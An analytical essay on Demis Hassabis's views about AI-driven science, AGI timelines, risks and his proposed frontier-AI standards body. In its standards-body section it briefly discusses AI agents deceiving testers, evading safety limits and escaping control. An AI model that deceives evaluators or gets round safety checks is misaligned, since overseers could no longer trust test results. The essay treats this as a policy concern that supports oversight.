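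General models have since proved major open problems. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics until then, dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs the spacing of the prime numbers. Proofs separating major classes of computational problem appeared within the same ten days, as did many smaller results, some of them from a 16-year-old running AI software on her laptop. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

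Mathematics suits AI for the reasons Hassabis gives. The number of possible proofs is enormous, the objective is a proof with no gaps, and a program can check every step of a formal proof. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and learn which ones succeed without waiting for laboratory results.

Much of science has no such easy check and depends on judgement. A scientist who lacks it can waste years on a well-executed project. At IISc in February 2026, Hassabis called scientific taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic. He thought machines would need to do their own experiments to develop it, as graduate students do. In *AI and science with Demis Hassabis*, Paul Nurse, a Nobel-winning biologist, said language models could get a survey of the literature started but that the results were boring. Both men spoke before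 the proofs of late 2026, but those proofs are weak evidence that AI has acquired taste, because people chose the problems.

Klein therefore underestimated general models, but specialised ones are still worth building. Drug designers still rely on models built for molecules. Isomorphic Labs combines its simulation models with AI agents that reason about biology, much as Hassabis expected in 2023 that general models would call on specialised ones. Hassabis told the audience at IISc that building one general system and adapting it to many fields was probably more efficient than building hundreds of separate ones. That is a good economic argument where the general system can learn the field, but it is weaker where data are missing, for example on toxicity in humans, because a better general model does not supply the measurements.

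Hassabis has also moved closer to Klein's position, even though he leads a company's chatbot effort. He told his Stanford audience that he would ideally have developed AGI slowly in a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it arrived ten years later. In the meantime, researchers would have turned parts of the technology into specialised systems to cure diseases. He said this became impossible once chatbots made AI commercially valuable. McDowell also records him complaining that AI had produced too few unequivocal benefits and that there should be "20 AlphaFolds". This supports Klein's complaint that commercial investment had gone elsewhere.

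### Do experiments set the pace?

The strongest objection to Hassabis's vision is that most sciences lack experiments and data more than ideas. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who works on clinical trial reform, makes this case for medicine in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She was answering Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, but her argument applies equally to Hassabis. She separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. About 90% of drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But researchers would still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to take its course.

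Her best example is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat whose bone loss closely resembles that of women after menopause. Partly as a result, 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Better predictions haven't been enough to draw many companies into the field, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare enough that a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, and it can cost up to $1 billion.

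Trials also limit how fast AI models improve. AI companies train their models mostly on data from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to human biology. Better models need more human data, and much of it can come only from trials. Fiona Marshall, the head of biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, is more hopeful. She thinks AI could eventually cut five years from the average time it takes to discover a drug, but agrees that no algorithm can bypass human safety trials (Fortune, 2026).

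Hassabis accepts that trials are a bottleneck. In an interview on the 20VC podcast, reported by the news site Hvylya, he said regulators will change once perhaps a dozen AI-designed drugs have gone through the whole process. They could then compare the models' predictions with what happened in patients. If the predictions held up, regulators might drop some steps, such as animal tests, and speed up the trials that establish the right dose. AI could also use patients' genes to match them to drugs, so that each trial would include more people likely to benefit.

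This is a reasonable plan for the long run, but those first dozen drugs have to get through the slow system before they can help to change it. The osteoporosis case also shows that good predictions alone are not enough to loosen regulatory requirements. Regulators can accept a quicker measure in place of the final outcome, such as bone density instead of fractures, but Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted, held up mainly by scattered data, poor funding and a slow approval process. Governments could fix much of that without AI.

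For biology more broadly, Hassabis hopes to move most of the searching from the laboratory to a computer. His goal is a virtual cell, a simulation accurate enough for biologists to test thousands of changes on it and use the laboratory only to confirm the best ones. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this might make experiments a hundred times faster, and that he would probably start with yeast, a well-understood single-celled organism.

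The virtual cell faces the same shortage of data. In Y Combinator's 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said a full version was probably about ten years away and that there was not yet enough data to build one. His team had started with the cell nucleus because it is relatively self-contained. He said that filming a living cell in fine detail without killing it would help enormously, but he knew of no technique that could do this. Nurse, who has discussed the idea with him for decades, said at the Royal Society that biologists had not collected much of their data in a uniform way. Hassabis also expects automated laboratories within about five years. They could produce more data, but researchers studying a slow disease would still have to wait for it to progress.

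AI is likely to speed up some sciences much more than others. Mathematicians have felt the effect first because they need no experiments. Fusion researchers can do a lot in simulators before using a real machine. Medical researchers will probably wait longest for the full benefit.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis thinks coming up with a great conjecture is harder than proving one. Speaking to Manyika, he named the Riemann hypothesis as the kind of conjecture he would like an AI to come up with. A human, Bernhard Riemann, came up with it, though AI has since helped to prove it.

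To test for this kind of creativity, Hassabis proposes training a system only on what people knew before Einstein's theory of general relativity, which explains gravity as the curving of space and time, and seeing whether it can find the theory. Reports differ on the cut-off date because Hassabis has given several: 1900 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, 1910 in a piece he wrote with Manyika, and "say 1911" at IISc. A system trained only on knowledge up to 1900 would also have to discover special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, while a 1911 cut-off would let the training data include that theory and Einstein's early insight that gravity and acceleration feel the same from inside a closed box. Even with both, Einstein did not complete the general theory until 1915.

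Hassabis said in February 2026 that the systems of the time could not pass. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had offered an explanation a few weeks earlier in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). He argues that language models are good at finding patterns in many examples and increasingly good at deducing what follows from given assumptions. But Einstein had very little experimental data from which to find a pattern, and he had to invent his starting assumptions because he could not deduce them. Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly do the later mathematics if given those assumptions. He suggests that a system would need a model of the physical world as well as text to invent them. His paper came before the mathematical results of late 2026, but those results are mostly deduction, which he expected AI to master.

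Researchers have begun trying versions of the idea. *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, describes work on whether language models trained only on historical knowledge can retrace great discoveries. A fair test is hard to arrange. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train a modern model, so a model might fail only because it had too little training text. A few later documents with the wrong date could give the answer away. The instructions could also give it away, because a researcher who asks for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity has already chosen the question for the model.

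A system that passed without such help would show that it can form a deep new hypothesis from the evidence available at the time. Before calling it AGI, Hassabis would want several such achievements, such as inventing a game as elegant as Go, and he would want it to stop failing at simple tasks. Physicists would still have to test its theory. Einstein finished his in 1915, and astronomers had to wait for the solar eclipse of 1919 to measure whether the Sun's gravity bent starlight as he had predicted.

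## When did Hassabis expect AGI, and what dangers did he see?

Hassabis expected AGI soon, even by a standard as demanding as the Einstein test. On 2 May 2023, ten weeks before Klein's episode, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove (2023) reports in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* that he saw no reason for progress to slow and thought it might speed up.

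He was a little more careful in his July interview with The Verge. Patel remarked that car executives had been promising self-driving cars in five years for the past five years, and asked how many years away AGI was. Hassabis said he would not be surprised by something like AGI within the next decade, but the date depended on how many big breakthroughs were still missing. If making existing systems larger was enough, AGI might come quickly. But progress might also stall until developers found new ideas, and nobody could predict when that would happen. He said nobody knew which was the case, so his laboratory would push as hard as possible on both larger systems and new ideas.

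### A date that moved closer

程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, writes that Hassabis long put AGI at least five to ten years away, then shortened this to three to five years at the start of 2026. 澎湃新闻 (The Paper, a Shanghai news site) reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that he shortened it again that year, to two to three years. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* includes an interview from the middle of 2026.

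| When he spoke | His estimate | Implied arrival | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 | Bove |
| 2024 | At least five to ten years | 2029 to 2034, or later | 程 |
| 2025 | At least five to ten years | 2030 to 2035, or later | 程 |
| Mid-2026 | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

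The rows for 2024 and 2025 are less precise than the others because 程 was summarising years of interviews in one phrase. The reports agree about October but differ on when the estimate fell to three to five years. 程 puts the change in early 2026. 澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, then narrowed this to three to five years, give or take one, at Stanford in June.

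A forecaster who keeps predicting 2030 will give a wait one year shorter each year, so a shorter wait does not necessarily mean that he has changed his mind. If Hassabis had kept to 2030, he would have said "about three and a half years" in October 2026. He said two to three, so his date had moved about a year closer. If 程's summary is right, his wait had stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, which means the date had slipped by a year, as it had for the car executives.

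The October estimate also falls within the one from May 2023. Hassabis has moved his latest date for AGI from 2033 to 2029, but his estimate no longer includes the earliest dates either. More than three years after he said "just a few years", he does not think AGI has arrived.

When AGI arrives depends partly on how it is defined. 程 notes wryly that a competitor's AGI had supposedly arrived the month before. Hassabis regards high scores on fixed tests of science, mathematics and coding as improvements at narrow tasks, which fall short of what he means by AGI. Someone with a less demanding definition could say that the same systems had already fulfilled his forecast.

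He told Axios that he had become more confident because the industry seemed to have found the right technical path and because AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were starting to work. This partly answers the question he had left open in 2023. 澎湃新闻 also cites the progress of Isomorphic Labs as a reason for the October forecast. That reason is less convincing, because better models of molecules are weak evidence of how soon a general system will arrive.

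*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to an interview in which Hassabis gave the three-to-five-year figure. He had just said that AI systems were strong at some things, surprisingly weak at others, and still far from inventing their own scientific hypotheses. The post expresses surprise that he then put AGI so close, and points out that many such predictions have failed since the field began. That record is a good reason to distrust a confident date, though it doesn't settle whether this one is wrong. Hassabis also sometimes chooses his words for effect. He admitted to Axios that phrases such as "foothills of the singularity" were a little provocative, and said he used them partly to make governments and economists prepare.

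### The dangers he named in 2023

The New York Times listed a TIME profile of Hassabis, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, with Klein's episode. In the profile, published in January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis said AI was "on the cusp" of being able to make tools that could deeply damage civilisation. Much of his worry was about other developers. He advised against "moving fast and breaking things", Facebook's old approach of releasing a technology first and repairing the harm later. He said many people working on AI were like experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material, and that the public were their guinea pigs.

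The magazine gave its own examples of misuse. Researchers building an AI to design drugs had found that they could easily get it to design deadly chemicals instead, and policy experts inside AI laboratories were asking what to do if a rogue state took over a model to run a hacking campaign.

Hassabis also told The Verge that someone without the skill to build a powerful system might still be able to misuse one by adapting a version its makers had released openly. He thought open release was acceptable in 2023 because the systems were too weak to be very risky, but expected the question to become important as they improved. Patel asked whether governments would then have to limit what a person could run on a MacBook. Hassabis said he had no answer, and that society would have to weigh the benefits against the risks. He also had no answer for what to do if a country such as North Korea refused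 to follow rules that everyone else had accepted. He wanted international agreement but did not know how likely it was.

DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts about releasing AlphaFold, including biologists, bioethicists and biosecurity specialists. They concluded that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and DeepMind made small changes to the set of structures it published. The consultation worked because AlphaFold does one thing, so a few dozen specialists could think through how somebody might abuse it, whereas no similar panel could foresee every use of a general model.

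In May 2023 Hassabis also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not explain how AI might cause extinction, so people with different fears could sign it.

When Patel asked about it, Hassabis said he did not think this outcome was likely and did not know when it might become possible, but that the
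 concern was not about the technology of 2023 or the next few years. He had signed because he wanted people to use the next five or ten years for research, rather than start thinking about it just before it happened. Above all he wanted better tests, since the existing proposals for checking whether a model was safe seemed to him more philosophical than practical.

This is somewhat at odds with his forecast. In May he had said that AGI might be only a few years away, but in July he treated the gravest danger from AGI as more than a few years away. If his October 2026 estimate is right, researchers will have had between five and six and a half years from the July interview, which is close to the shorter of the two periods he gave.

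Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers cannot stop or correct, got less attention in these interviews than misuse. Patel asked whether combining several AI systems might produce behaviour nobody had predicted. Hassabis agreed that researchers should study this in advance, then returned to discussing bad actors. He was more direct by 2026, when he told Axios that all the leading laboratories were working towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI, and that such systems carried risks. So far he saw only a "soft" version, in which coding agents made human engineers more productive.

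### A standards body for frontier AI

In July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body to run the kind of tests he had asked for three years earlier. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The AI industry would probably provide most of the funding, which would have to be large enough to hire excellent researchers and pay for the computing power to test very large models.

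The body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and call any model that scored above certain thresholds "frontier-class". The rule would apply to open and closed models from any country. Start-ups and universities whose models fell below the thresholds would be exempt. A company with a frontier-class model would be expected to publish technical details, protect its systems from intruders, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

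Companies would then share each frontier model with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It could also test AI agents for deception and attempts to get around safety limits. It would update the tests often, perhaps every three months at first. The companies would help write the early tests, but the body should eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

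All this would be voluntary at first. Once the body had shown that its tests worked, the government could make them compulsory, and a frontier model would have to pass before its maker could sell it in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could tighten the rules further and even coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Hassabis hopes other countries will base international standards on the American ones.

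The plan addresses several of his 2023 complaints. Careless competitors would eventually face the same test as careful ones, and a company that slowed down under a joint agreement would not necessarily lose its lead to a rival. But the plan has weak points, and he does not answer all of them.

Some of the dangers arise before the tests, which take place just before release. A company can use a self-improving model in its own research for months without selling it to anyone. Hassabis names control of such systems as a future problem, but only the good practices in his plan apply inside the laboratory, and companies would only be encouraged to follow them. "Up to 30 days" is also a maximum, so a company could hand over its model two days before release and still comply with the wording.

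A regulator that depends on the industry's fees and uses its tests may also become reluctant to fail its products. Hassabis's safeguards are the independent experts, federal oversight and the later move to secret tests. These would help, but the regulator would depend most on the companies in its early years, which are the years that matter according to his own forecast.

Klein worried that outside audits could give people false confidence in models nobody understands, and that worry applies here too. Hassabis would presumably answer that the tests would become law only after they had proved effective. That is sensible for hacking, where testers can see whether a model breaks into a practice system. Proving that a test for deception works is much harder, because a model that successfully deceived the testers would pass.

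Hassabis is vaguest about the slowdown. He does not say what would trigger it, who would decide, or how long it would last. He also does not explain how the body would bring in a foreign laboratory that did not want to sell in America. Without those details, the slowdown is closer to a hope than a mechanism, although it is unusual for the head of a leading AI company to put the idea in writing.

### Is wrong regulation worse than none?

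Three months later, in an October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal, Hassabis sounded much less keen on rules. By 程's account, he said it is completely wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, because they will almost certainly regulate it wrongly, which does more harm than a lack of regulation. 澎湃新闻 reports a slightly narrower objection, to rushing to legislate before people understand the technology.

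On the narrower reading, he was consistent. His standards body would start with voluntary tests, revise them every few months and make them law only once they worked, which would help avoid a bad law written in a hurry. He also told the newspaper that it was not enough to talk about risks without offering practical solutions, and the July plan is one of a sort.

The broader reading is hard to reconcile with what he had said earlier in the year. In July he called for urgent action because progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology, but in October he gave the same lack of understanding as a reason to hold back. He had also wanted work on safety to go faster, and had told Axios that the government's first moves back towards safety were a step in the right direction. Those moves included a possible executive order making companies test new models before release, which would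 be a form of regulation.

The remark also leaves out the risk of waiting. If AGI is two to three years away, a government that waits until it understands the technology may still be waiting when AGI arrives. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book about DeepMind, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In an interview titled *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (Higgins, 2026), he argued that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better, and that Europe will have to follow America's lead. Bad rules can do harm, for example by protecting large companies from small ones, but a legislature can repeal them. It may not be able to undo the kind of harm that Hassabis put alongside nuclear war.

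### Warning of a race while running in it

In 2023, Patel challenged Hassabis for signing a warning about extinction while trying to beat OpenAI and Microsoft. The dates make this look worse. In January he urged competitors to be more careful, and in April he took charge of a merged laboratory that Google had created to move faster. In May, according to Bove, he said the company's current priority was putting AI into more products. He told The Verge that he was incredibly competitive and wanted to be first.

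Google called its approach "bold and responsible", and Hassabis accepted that there was a tension between the two, which he called creative. Being bold meant pursuing the benefits for medicine and science, while being responsible meant trying to foresee problems, which he thought social media companies had failed to do. He conceded that there would still be mistakes. These aims leave open what Google would do when they conflicted, for instance if a safety check threatened to delay a product while a rival was ready to release.

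Hassabis's 2026 essay comes close to making a better defence. He wrote in it that AI developers were "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and were not giving themselves time to get the next step right. If one careful laboratory drops out of such a race, the others carry on, perhaps with less care. On this view, it makes sense to keep competing while pressing for rules that would slow everybody at once. His remark at Stanford that he would have preferred to develop AGI slowly in a research centre is consistent with this defence.

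But every competitor can say this, and each new one makes the race harder to stop. The argument would be stronger if Hassabis had named something that Google would give up without waiting for the others. He told Axios that he was discussing safety measures with the heads of other leading laboratories but would not say which. InternetUA's *Це вже скоро* (2026) reports that in October he said winning meant helping humanity bring AGI into the world safely and for everyone's benefit. He may well mean it, but a rival could say the same and still want to build AGI first.

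Google gave Hassabis little room to slow down that year, even as he was preparing to ask the whole field for more time. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that DeepMind had to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Anthropic had just previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos, and Google was trying to catch up.

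### From chief executive to chair

Google announced Hassabis's change of role on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and kept his position at Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked with Hassabis for more than 13 years, took over the research, the Gemini models and the daily running of the laboratory. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai.

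Hassabis presented the decision as his own. In a statement quoted in ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), he said AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai described him as stepping up.

Reporters found less flattering circumstances. Nolan notes that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was months behind its June target. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate, for Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news. The Financial Times spoke to more than ten current and former employees, and 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese summary of its report, describes the change as mainly a transfer of control over AI from London to Silicon Valley. Kavukcuoglu had already moved to California, where he works near Brin. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*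 (2026) reports fresh concern that Google was taking away what remained of DeepMind's independence.

These accounts are compatible. A friend told the Financial Times that Hassabis was relieved and excited because he did not have to move to America, kept a good deal of influence and could spend more time on drug discovery. Google wanted someone in California to push Gemini harder, and he seems to have wanted to do something else. The reports do not support the idea that he left in protest at the race.

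The move weakens the charge of hypocrisy, since he no longer runs Google's side of the competition from day to day. He also loses some of the influence that was the best excuse for competing. As chair he can argue for a slowdown, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would have to carry it out.
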